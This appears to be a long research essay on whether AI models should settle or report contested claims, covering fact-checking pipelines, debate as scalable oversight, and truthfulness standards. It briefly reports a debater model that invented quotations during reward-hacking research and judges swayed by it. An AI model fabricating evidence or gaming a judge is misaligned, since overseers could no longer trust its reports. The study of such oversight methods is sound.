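The models' mistakes suggest what happens when a problem is less tidy. The only problem that no model solved showed a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, and the intended solution did not follow the wording exactly. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a researcher having to work out the physics behind slightly imprecise data. Opus solved another problem without web search but failed it with web search, because it used the starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data in the question. Two weaker models found a paper about five dimensions and applied its formulas unchanged to a problem about four.

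Disputes that depend on testimony are even harder to settle by calculation. Suppose two people met in private and disagree about whether one promised the other a job. A model can check each account for inconsistencies and compare it with emails or diaries. If both accounts are consistent and there are no other records, better reasoning won't help, because the evidence would look the same whichever person was telling the truth. The verdict then depends on how reliable each person is, which the model has to learn from more testimony.

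The minimum wage dispute lies somewhere in between. An assistant that can run code might download the employment data and repeat each team's analysis to check some of what the economists report. But it could not determine from any dataset which stand-in for California to use.

A test on political claims also suggests that reasoning ability isn't the main obstacle. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. Scores are in macro F1, which averages performance over all the ratings and runs from 0 to 1. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that relied on their own knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and reasoning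 added only 0.06 on average. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

The researchers concluded that the models mainly lacked access to the right information. But the summaries came from the organisation whose ratings served as the correct answers. The high score therefore mainly shows that a model can recognise a verdict somebody else has already reached, which is much easier than reaching one.

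### How an automated fact-checking system reaches a verdict

Researchers who build fact-checking systems divide the work into steps, which makes it easier to see where a verdict goes wrong. Take the sentence "In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage to $20 for all fast-food workers, which cut fast-food employment." A typical system would proceed as follows:

1. Split the text into separate claims. Here there are three: that the minimum wage rose to $20 in April 2024, that the rise covered all fast-food workers, and that it cut employment.
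2. Search for evidence on each claim.
3. Judge whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Combine these judgements into a verdict.

A perfect system would find that the evidence supports the date and amount and conflicts on employment. It would also find that the evidence refutes the claim about coverage, because the law applies only to large chains. The sentence as a whole is false because of that mistake.

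A system that doesn't split the sentence may approve all of it because, as *CREDENCE* (2026) describes, strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh the evidence against a third. A system that does split the sentence may still combine the verdicts badly. The one in *CREDENCE* gives the whole claim the label that most of its parts received. If its search on employment turned up only the paper by Clemens and colleagues, it would label two of the three parts as supported, and therefore the whole false sentence too. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improves results when each part has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. Otherwise, splitting can make no difference or even make results worse.

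The search can go wrong even when it returns no false pages. It may find only one side's research, or count both versions of Clemens and colleagues' paper as separate studies. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) identifies mismatched dates as a particular problem with web evidence. For example, a page from before April 2024 could lead the system to reject the correct figure of $20. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that evidence often looks contradictory when a system has retrieved only part of it. Better search helps, but *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) found that verdicts improved less than the search did.

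The system also has to work out what each passage implies. Dube's finding that fewer workers left their employers after the law took effect doesn't show that no jobs disappeared, because workers can stay longer even if employers offer fewer positions. Clemens and colleagues estimate a loss relative to places without the law, so the total number of fast-food jobs could still have risen. A system that misreads such passages can still reach the right verdict by luck. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that on current benchmarks the evidence a system cites often doesn't justify the claim. A user who opened such a citation would find a page on the right topic that doesn't establish the point.

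At the last step, the claim about employment needs the label "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", which systems rarely apply correctly. It is one of four verdicts in AVeriTeC, a standard test set of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. The others are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists systems that gave the right verdict more than 70 percent of the time. But *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports that every model it tested had an F1 score below 0.18 on the conflicting label. The score is 1 if a system applies a label to exactly the right claims, and falls towards 0 as the system misses some or picks wrong ones. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that no system scored above 0.1 on either the conflicting label or "not enough evidence" in a contest between research teams on the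 same dataset.

The dataset is partly at fault. Its conflicting label covers both evidence that really conflicts and claims that rely on a one-sided selection of the evidence, so annotators found it hard to apply consistently. But models also seem to use the label too rarely. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave AI judges the evidence that human annotators had collected for 285 claims, 150 of them with the conflicting label. The judges under-used the verdicts that take neither side, although their instructions allowed them. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to rule on disputes, because it will tend to pick a side on California's jobs whether or not the evidence justifies it.

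Complete evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) follows one claim, about what a holiday honours, through an entire fact-checking system. The search found the sentence that settles the matter. The judging model labelled the claim "supported", but a validation step found no supporting passage and changed the label to "not enough information", and the final answer was wrong.

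### Debate as a way to expose mistakes

When one model both collects the evidence and gives the verdict, no one points out what it missed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using two opposing AI systems instead. They answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning. The method depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and its aim is to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

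One of their examples is counting prime numbers. A debater states how many primes there are up to 1,024 and how many are in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds, one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can rule on the total by adding, subtracting and testing one number, which is much faster than counting all the primes alone. For a range of a billion numbers, the debate takes about thirty rounds.

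Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a general version of this. Let H be a quick check that the judge can perform on a question q and the debaters' statements. A single adviser can prove anything of the form

∃x H(q, x)

which means that some statement x passes the check. With an opponent, the judge can also decide

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that some statement x passes whatever reply y the opponent makes. Every further round adds another statement or reply. With a single adviser the judge can handle the class NP, problems whose solutions are quick to check. Debates whose length grows moderately with the size of the question reach PSPACE, problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never gets the final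 check wrong.

They also ran a small experiment in which two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to a judge program that couldn't see the rest. One program had to argue for a wrong digit. The judge was right 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent when it saw six random pixels.

The debaters in this experiment couldn't lie about the pixels. Irving and colleagues regard such a restriction as essential, and say that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin. When a debate can't resolve a question, they want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. They also foresaw trouble with arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, because a debater can win by refuting one point even if the remaining points would be enough. The minimum wage dispute has both problems,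 because nobody can observe what would have happened in California without the law, and each side relies on many imperfect studies.

### Experiments with debate

By 2024 language models could hold such debates in ordinary language. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. AI judges were right 76 percent of the time after a debate and 48 percent without help, while human judges were right 88 and 60 percent of the time. The paper also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. With consultancy, AI judges were right 54 percent of the time and human judges 78 percent. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.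 But the judges had some ground truth, because a program verified which quotations came from the story.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, using only AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Much of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from debaters passing hidden information to the judge.

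These tests had answers that nobody disputes. Rahman and colleagues instead used 121 claims about COVID-19 and recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether a claim was true, heard from either two copies of GPT-4o on opposite sides or one copy acting as an adviser, and then judged the claim again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

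Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as research on "mirror life", and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the subject. The whole study had 507 human participants, and each judged only one case. Both studies found that debate improved accuracy (in percent):

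| Human judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Debate improves accuracy, but only modestly. In Carro and colleagues' test, people who judged after a debate with a strong model on each side did only somewhat better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Combining several people's judgements after a debate, with more weight for the more confident, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Letting groups of people discuss the debate brought no improvement. In Rahman and colleagues' study, sceptics also improved with a single adviser, and the advantage of debate among them was small enough to be due to chance.

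Rahman and colleagues took their correct answers from experts who had checked the claims against journal articles, and Carro and colleagues knew which of their statements were true. So the experiments show that debate can help people accept facts that others have already established. This supports the argument about settled claims that people wrongly treat as contested, but it is much weaker evidence about claims like the one on California's jobs, where nobody knows the correct answer.

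The results for single advisers matter too, because most people consult one assistant at a time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, about half of the participants who started out right ended up wrong when the adviser argued for the wrong answer. About three quarters of those who started out wrong changed to the right answer when the adviser argued for it. Defenders of verdicts can fairly reply that the experiments forced advisers to be wrong half the time, and that a good assistant would be wrong less often. But people still have limited protection when it is wrong, and *Beyond Detection* (2025) found that a debate-based system's mistaken explanations misled readers too.

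### When debate helps the judge

An assistant could also run the debate internally and have another model judge it, but this works less reliably than using human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Most of the other models tested the same way showed no significant change.

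Adding more AI judges didn't solve the problem, because copies of one model tend to make the same errors and follow the majority. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, and they gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time.

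In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge, testing five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer and another criticised or endorsed it. In three of the pairs, judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mostly because they stopped approving wrong answers. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the judges relied on the critic's word and did much less checking of their own. Almost all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

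Further rounds of debate may still help the weakest judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models, found that extra rounds helped more when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge. It also describes a debater that routinely invented quotations instead of criticising the mathematics, and a judge that was easily swayed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. The weakest judges did 6.3 percent better on average with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

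A judge can test an objection to a computer program by working through an example. In a dispute about a private meeting, the judge may have only the two debaters' accounts of what the two witnesses said. In the dispute about California's jobs, the judge can confirm that a figure appears in a paper and perhaps rerun the analysis, but can't observe the missing comparison. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold in fields where no program can check the answer.

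## The view that an assistant should report disputes rather than settle them

People can check how an assistant reports a dispute without knowing which side is right. Someone who doesn't know whether California's fast-food minimum wage law reduced employment can still open the paper by Clemens and colleagues and see whether the assistant quoted it correctly. Anyone who can see which pages the assistant retrieved can check whether it told the user that those pages conflict. A tester can also measure the assistant's calibration on questions that have since been answered.

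Nobody could check a promise that an assistant will be right about everything, because contested claims have no ground truth to compare its answers with. If the assistant gave a verdict on the minimum wage, for example, critics would call it wrong and the company would call it right, which would only repeat the existing argument about the minimum wage. Defenders of the modest view therefore want a modest commitment, which is a promise about how an assistant reports contested claims. The assistant can keep this promise without settling them.

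### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues gave the fullest version of this view in 2021. They start from an ambitious goal, a system that states only truths, and relax it twice. People often don't know what is false, so a workable rule can only forbid statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The system doesn't always know either, so the rule should penalise it only when it could have known. That leaves a rule against negligent falsehoods, which evaluators would apply with two tests:

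1. Was the statement unacceptably likely to be false? Evaluators can use everything they know by the time they judge, including facts that came to light after the system made the statement.
2. Could an AI system of the time have recognised this? Here evaluators count only the information that the system could easily reach, or that its developer should have given it.

The threshold for "unacceptably likely" to be false depends on the subject and on how confident the statement sounded. A statement that is more than 50 percent likely to be true can still fail the standard if the system presented it as certain.

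Suppose an assistant tells a Californian fast-food worker in 2026 that the minimum wage is $16. The statement is false, and an assistant with web search could easily have found that out, so it fails both tests. An assistant without web access whose training ended in August 2023, before the state passed its fast-food wage law, couldn't have known. Evaluators might still hold its developer responsible for not giving it access to current law.

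The second test requires a standard for what AI of the time could do, and Evans and colleagues suggest comparing the system with others built for similar purposes. Their example is an AI salesperson that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind, UVB. The claim was negligent if almost every other sales system would describe the same hats more accurately or admit that it didn't know. If evaluators instead judged the system by its own capabilities, companies could escape blame by deploying systems that seem weak.

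This comparison fails if all the sales systems have the same incentive to exaggerate. Evaluators could instead score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1 and train a varied group of AI systems to predict these scores. A statement is negligent if both the evaluators and this benchmark group score it below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators give a statement 0.1. The statement is negligent if the benchmark systems give it 0.2, because AI of the time could detect that it was probably false. If they give it 0.6, the system that made the statement is not blamed, because AI of the time could not have detected the problem.

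Scores also make it possible to rate a whole system, but a plain average would let one outright lie disappear among many half-truths. Evans and colleagues propose counting each statement as

(1 − accuracy)^a

where a larger a puts more weight on severe falsehoods. With a = 1, four statements that each score 0.75 count as much as one that scores 0. With a = 2, they count only a quarter as much.

The evaluators don't need to know why the system made a statement or what it believed. They treat a sales system that lies for profit the same way as a faulty one that says the same thing by accident. The rule is therefore easier to apply than a rule against lying, though evaluators must still be able to tell what is likely to be false.

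### Questions that the evaluators can't settle

Some uncertain claims still allow a reasonable estimate. If an assistant predicts the weather on a given day next year, evaluators can compare its prediction with the usual weather for that date. But Evans and colleagues name two questions for which it is unclear how to make even a probabilistic guess: how common life is in the universe, and how minimum wage laws affect unemployment. People can give confident and contradictory answers to these questions without making any obvious mistake.

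They suggest that evaluators fail overconfident statements on such questions and pass all sufficiently unconfident ones. "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" would fail. It would pass if reworded to say that minimum wage laws "do not seem to substantially reduce employment" in most places, and that many people read the evidence differently. A flat statement that minimum wages do reduce employment would also fail. Evaluators don't need to know which side is right, because they penalise only the certainty of a statement.

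A statement can include a probability and still be confident. Evans and colleagues imagine a system announcing that it has considered all the evidence and that God is exactly 72 percent likely to exist. The probability is moderate, but the system is very sure of it and doesn't encourage the listener to consult other sources, as an unconfident statement would. An assistant that puts a 63 percent chance on job losses in California, without indicating how uncertain that figure is, could have the same problem.

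An assistant can still tell the user a lot about a question it can't settle. For example, it can report what every survey of economists has found about the minimum wage, and summarise the arguments on each side. Each of those statements is easy to verify. Evans and colleagues compare such an assistant to a knowledgeable journalist whom users can ask about anything.

A journalist can also mislead people by choosing which facts to report, and an assistant that described only Clemens and colleagues' paper could do the same without saying anything false. Evans and colleagues rely on follow-up questions to expose this. The user could ask whether a day of researching the subject on their own would be likely to change their view. The assistant would then have to admit that it might, or else make a statement that evaluators could show to be false. Evans and colleagues call this truthfulness amplification,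 because it uses a system's reliability on checkable questions to learn about harder ones. The method only helps users who already suspect that something is missing.

The rule also allows absurd claims that are stated cautiously. An assistant could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues accept this because someone has to challenge a consensus when it is mistaken. They suggest that a stricter version could require the assistant to state the consensus whenever it disagrees.

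### What still needs a judge

Evaluators can apply different rules to settled and unsettled questions only if they know which is which, and people disagree about that too. If evaluators wrongly treated the link between vaccines and autism as an open question, they would fail an assistant for overconfidence when it flatly denied the link. They would penalise a view that some economists hold if they wrongly treated the minimum wage question as settled. Evans and colleagues count a question as settled when the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree. This is a sensible definition, but somebody has to decide who has investigated thoroughly, and economists disagree even about what their own profession thinks of minimum wages.

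So the rule reduces adjudication but doesn't eliminate it. Evaluators no longer have to choose between Dube and Clemens, but they still have to judge whether serious economists disagree and whether a statement sounded too certain. Those judgements are usually easier, but they will sometimes be wrong, even if no political group gains control of the evaluators. Evans and colleagues therefore want the developer to be able to present evidence, and evaluators to publish their reasoning and keep many of their judgements provisional. To keep costs down, software could examine most of the suspicious statements and leave the hard cases to panels of experts or juries of ordinary people with time to study the issue.

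Evaluators also need to understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost all questions. This is no longer a safe assumption, because GPT-6 Astra has corrected physicists' solutions to their own research problems. If evaluators penalise every claim they can't verify, users lose the system's better understanding, but if they accept all such claims, the system can lie without penalty. This problem is much smaller for quotations and citations, which people can check however capable the system becomes.

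### Saying who makes a claim

A rule against negligent falsehoods leaves a system free to say nothing. An assistant that replied "experts disagree" to every hard question would rarely break it. Evans and colleagues also describe a broader kind of truthfulness, which includes being informative, not misleading people with true statements and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. They consider it too vague to enforce. Four more specific commitments cover much of the same ground, and each asks more of an assistant than the one before:

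1. Attribute: tell the user who makes each contested claim, and where.
2. Disclose conflict: tell the user when serious sources contradict each other.
3. Match confidence to evidence: sound only as sure as the evidence justifies.
4. Make checking easy: let the user confirm all this with little effort.

Software can enforce part of the commitment to attribute. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that gives each answer with the title of a web page and a quotation from it. When the model writes a quotation, the software restricts it to exact passages from the retrieved pages, so it can't invent one.

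An exact quotation can still be irrelevant, so Menick and colleagues asked people whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support all of it. Answers met both conditions 80 percent of the time on factual questions and 67 percent on questions that called for an explanation. When the model skipped the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90 and 80 percent.

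Those scores measure whether evidence supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. The system gave the model web pages from any source, and the model sometimes picked misleading evidence even from authoritative collections of text. Menick and colleagues conclude that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". They also point out that the model may not have based its answer on the quotation. An assistant can therefore fully meet the commitment to attribute and still mislead a user about the minimum wage by quoting only one side.

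Wikipedia has had a similar commitment for about two decades. Its verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that material comes from a reliable published source, and editors may remove a disputed statement that has no citation. An editor who knows that something is true still can't add it without a source. For years the policy summed this up as "verifiability, not truth". The policy lets strangers who disagree about a subject write an article together, because they can agree on what a source states even when they disagree about whether it is right.

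### Telling the user about a conflict

The commitment to disclose conflict would stop an assistant from quoting only one side. If it has found both Clemens and colleagues' paper and Dube's, it has to tell the user that the two conflict. A tester can check this by comparing the answer with the pages the assistant retrieved. The tester would also have to run a separate search to see whether the assistant missed anything important, because an assistant that searched carelessly would have no conflict to disclose.

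An assistant can't report every disagreement, since someone denies almost any claim. Wikipedia's due weight policy requires articles to cover the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold them. Its article on the Earth therefore doesn't treat a flat Earth as a rival theory. An assistant following this policy would describe both sides of the dispute about California's jobs, but wouldn't present a link between vaccines and autism as one of two competing scientific views.

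Under due weight, much of the argument is about sources rather than claims. Wikipedia's editors often disagree about whether a newspaper or institute is reliable, and they keep a public list of their conclusions about sources that come up often. This saves work because one decision about a newspaper applies to thousands of its articles, but the editors are still adjudicating. An assistant would have to make similar decisions in seconds, in a private conversation where no editor can object.

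### Sounding as sure as the evidence allows

Listing both sides tells the user that a dispute exists, but not whether the evidence favours one side. To keep the commitment on confidence, the assistant has to weigh the evidence, so this commitment comes closest to requiring a verdict. The verdict can still be modest, because the assistant may answer "probably", "possibly" or "nobody knows", and testers can compare its choice of words with its record of accuracy.

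Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from a research organisation for tools that help people work out what to trust, includes tests of this kind. Forethought suggests grading stated probabilities with proper scoring rules, which are formulas that reward a system for reporting its real estimate. The simplest is the squared error. If a system gives a claim probability q, its penalty is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. For a claim with a 70 percent chance of being true, the average penalty is

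0.7 · (1 − q)² + 0.3 · q²

This penalty is 0.21 if the system reports 70 percent, 0.25 if it reports 50 percent and 0.30 if it reports certainty. Exaggerating therefore raises the penalty. So does reporting 50 percent, which a test of calibration alone can miss. Forethought also wants to penalise hedging that hides what a system is committing itself to.

Nobody can calculate this penalty for a claim about California's jobs without knowing whether the claim is true. A tester would have to rely on the assistant's record on similar questions that researchers have resolved, and on whether its wording fits the evidence it cites. If the assistant cites one study with a wide margin of error and concludes that the law "clearly" reduced employment, anyone could spot that mistake without knowing the law's actual effect.

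### Making the checks easy

An assistant could keep its other commitments in a form that nobody has time to check, such as a long answer with forty links to long documents. *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* (2026), a forum post, starts from the observation that people rarely open the small citation links that chatbots provide. The post's author wants answers built around checking from the start. The assistant would:

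- find a primary source and answer with an exact quotation from it, long enough for the reader to see what it means;
- name the person who wrote it, and where one person is quoting another, name both;
- let the reader expand the quotation into the full document with the passage highlighted;
- have a fast, cheap model confirm that the quotation is accurate;
- label its own inferences as inferences.

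If a user asked what share of American papers find job losses, an assistant working this way would credit the 79.3 percent figure to Neumark and Shirley, as reported by the Cato Institute, so the user would not mistake one finding for two. More broadly, the author wants every claim from an AI to come with a human who is responsible for it.

Part of this already works. The instructions described in the post make Claude reply with a one-line summary, a quotation and a dated link. If Claude can't find a reliable source, they tell it to say so rather than guess at the wording. But they also tell Claude to choose the single best source for each claim unless the user asks for a comparison. On the minimum wage, that would give the user an accurate, well-labelled quotation from only one side. For higher stakes, the post proposes that a more capable model look for evidence that supports or contradicts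 the claim, again in exact quotations. An assistant would need that step for every contested claim, not only for important ones.

Commenters on the post pointed out further limits. One reported that Claude's web version had instructions to keep quotations under 15 words, and another suspected that companies restrict quotations to avoid copyright lawsuits. A third said that quotations work only when somebody has already written down the fact the user wants, at a level the user can follow. The author agreed that most requests don't meet this condition, and proposed that for those the model write an explanation from the sources and then check each claim against them, with the sources still in view. These checks are harder than matching a quotation, because the model has to judge whether a paraphrase is fair.

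Forethought would extend the checks beyond the page an assistant cites. With provenance tracing, a user could select any claim and see the chain of citations behind it, back to the original data. Software would break documents into single claims, follow their references and look for sources that cite each other in a circle. A user who traced the rival estimates for California would find that Clemens et al. and Dube relied on the same two government datasets, which readers can't tell from either headline figure.

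Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to this, but warns that errors accumulate when models process each other's output. A model that reads each link in a chain correctly 95 percent of the time will get all the links in a chain of five right only 77 percent of the time. Forethought calls citations and provenance "largely objective", whereas credibility scores require subjective judgements. For scoring people's records on controversial subjects, its best guess is to let users choose which sources to trust or to mark the claims as controversial, both of which avoid giving a verdict.

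Forethought also proposes a test for what it calls "pedantic mode", in which a model's individual statements avoid being even ambiguously false. A program would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model, compare each with the sources, and penalise any statement that can be read as false. For example, a reader could take "California's law reduced fast-food employment by 3.5 percent" to mean that there were fewer jobs than before, which Clemens and colleagues don't claim. A pedantic version would be "Clemens and colleagues estimate that employment was about 3.5 percent lower after two years than it would have been without the law". This is longer, but a reader can confirm it by opening the paper. When sources conflict, attributed statements like this one are the easiest to defend, so training a model on such a test would probably push it towards attribution.

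### What the developers have published

The two best-known developers of assistants have published rules for their models that contain parts of these commitments. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", while remaining accurate on politically sensitive subjects. It should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It should also express calibrated uncertainty, even where that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies.

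That last rule goes beyond reporting disputes, since it lets Claude conclude that an official body is wrong or too sure of itself. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and they consider it a breach of honesty to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. But they want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that it could make their opinions more alike.

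These rules are harder to check from outside than the modest commitments. Askell and colleagues use "truthful" to mean sincerely asserting only what Claude believes, which Evans and colleagues would call honesty. An outsider can't easily establish what Claude believes or whether it was vague on purpose. This difficulty follows from a deliberate choice by Askell and colleagues, who generally prefer good judgement to strict rules and acknowledge that this makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate.

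OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of direct instructions to the model, with a chain of command for resolving conflicts between them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the instructions in an earlier edition, including "assume an objective point of view", "do not lie" and "express uncertainty". The first two are user-level rules, meaning defaults that a user can change, so a user who asked for a one-sided essay on the minimum wage could get one. The third is a guideline, which context can override more easily.

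OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. When a claim is contested, users often build one side's answer into the question. Someone who asks why California's law destroyed so many fast-food jobs assumes that it did, which economists dispute, and an assistant that only lists reasons takes a side without appearing to.

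Neither company guarantees that its models follow these rules. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and OpenAI describes its Spec as a target for training and evaluation.

### Three answers to the minimum wage question

A user who asks whether minimum wage laws reduce employment might get a flat verdict:

> No. Minimum wage laws do not reduce employment.

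An assistant that wanted to avoid taking sides might give a bare report of disagreement:

> Experts disagree about this.

An assistant that tried to keep all four commitments might answer like this, with each name linked to the relevant passage:

> Minimum wage increases probably reduce employment a little, but economists disagree about how much. Dube and Zipperer gathered 88 studies. In the typical published one, a law that raises the affected workers' pay by 10 percent reduces their employment by about 1.3 percent. Neumark and Shirley reviewed the American research and found that most estimates are negative. Economists also disagree about California's 2024 fast-food law. Clemens and colleagues estimate that it reduced employment by about 3.5 percent after two years, while Dube's estimates are scattered around zero. The teams built their comparisons differently, and no data can show what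 would have happened without the law. I think job losses are usually small, but I'm much less sure about California.

| Commitment | Flat verdict | "Experts disagree" | Attributed, graded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | No | No | Yes |
| Disclose conflict | No | Only that it exists | Yes |
| Match confidence to evidence | No | No | Arguably |
| Make checking easy | No | No | Yes |

A flat "yes" would be as overconfident as the flat "no", and both would violate the rule against negligent falsehoods. One may be closer to the truth, but both leave out the disagreement and give the user no reason to believe them.

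"Experts disagree" is true, so it would pass that rule. But the user doesn't learn which experts disagree, what they disagree about or how far apart they are. Most of the dispute is about whether the losses are small or close to zero in particular cases, but a user could easily conclude that economists have no idea. The same reply to the parent who asks about vaccines and autism would create a false balance. Even the hedged sentence that Evans and colleagues offer as acceptable mentions that many people disagree but doesn't name any of them.

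The most useful claim in the longer answer, that "losses are usually small", is also its weakest, because it is the assistant's own judgement. A user can confirm within minutes what each group of economists found, but Neumark, whose study with Rodriguez-Lopez found a much larger negative effect, could object to that claim. The assistant could remove it and leave the user to weigh the studies, or keep it and mention Neumark's objection, which would lengthen an answer that some users will already find too full of caveats. If the assistant keeps the claim, it has given a small verdict, but it has labelled the verdict as its own and put the evidence next to it, so a user who distrusts its judgement can ignore that sentence and still use the rest.

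## Whether the reports alone can show which claim is true

Suppose three independent sources answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80 percent of the time. All three are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 percent of the questions and all three are wrong on 0.8 percent, so they agree unanimously on 52 percent. Now suppose each source is right only 20 percent of the time. All three are right on 0.8 percent and wrong on 51.2 percent, so they again agree on 52 percent. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, every pattern of answers is as common in one case as in the other:

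| | Sources right 80% of the time | Sources right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All three say yes | 26% | 26% |
| Two say yes, one says no | 24% | 24% |
| One says yes, two say no | 24% | 24% |
| All three say no | 26% | 26% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is correct | 98.5% | 1.5% |

A program that receives only the reports can't determine which column applies. More questions wouldn't help, because they would only measure the same percentages more precisely. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different states of the world produce the same data, so no analysis of the data can distinguish them.

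A truth discovery algorithm therefore needs an assumption from outside the data, usually that sources are mostly right. Dawid and Skene's method for combining doctors' opinions uses this assumption in its first step, when it takes the majority's view as its starting guess. If it started from the minority's view, it could settle on a solution that reversed every diagnosis and treated the good doctors as bad ones, and this solution would fit the reports equally well.

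Knowing how often "yes" is correct could also break the tie. If "yes" were correct for 70 percent of the questions, good sources would unanimously answer "yes" to 36 percent of them, and bad sources to only 16 percent. But the 70 percent is a fact about which answers are correct, and somebody would have to learn it from something other than the reports.

It is reasonable to assume that sources are mostly right about flight times. That assumption is riskier for contested claims, some of which are contested because a misconception is popular. Sources that are right about most things can still be mostly wrong about one subject, and their answers on that subject would look just like those of accurate sources.

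### How many sources there really are

Even when sources are mostly right, their agreement is strong evidence only if they are independent. The effective number of sources measures how much evidence a group provides when its members tend to make the same mistakes.

Record each source's error on a question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let v be the variance of this number, the same for every source, and let r be the average correlation between two sources' errors. If r is 0, one source's errors are unrelated to another's, and if r is 1, they always err together. The share of the n sources that are wrong has a variance of

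[n · v + n(n − 1) · r · v] / n² = v · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The first term comes from each source's own errors, and the second from the errors that pairs of sources share. For m independent sources, the variance would be v/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

So n correlated sources count as m independent ones. With r at 0.5, ten sources count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, and a hundred count as 1.98. Adding more sources can never raise the total above 1/r, which is 2.

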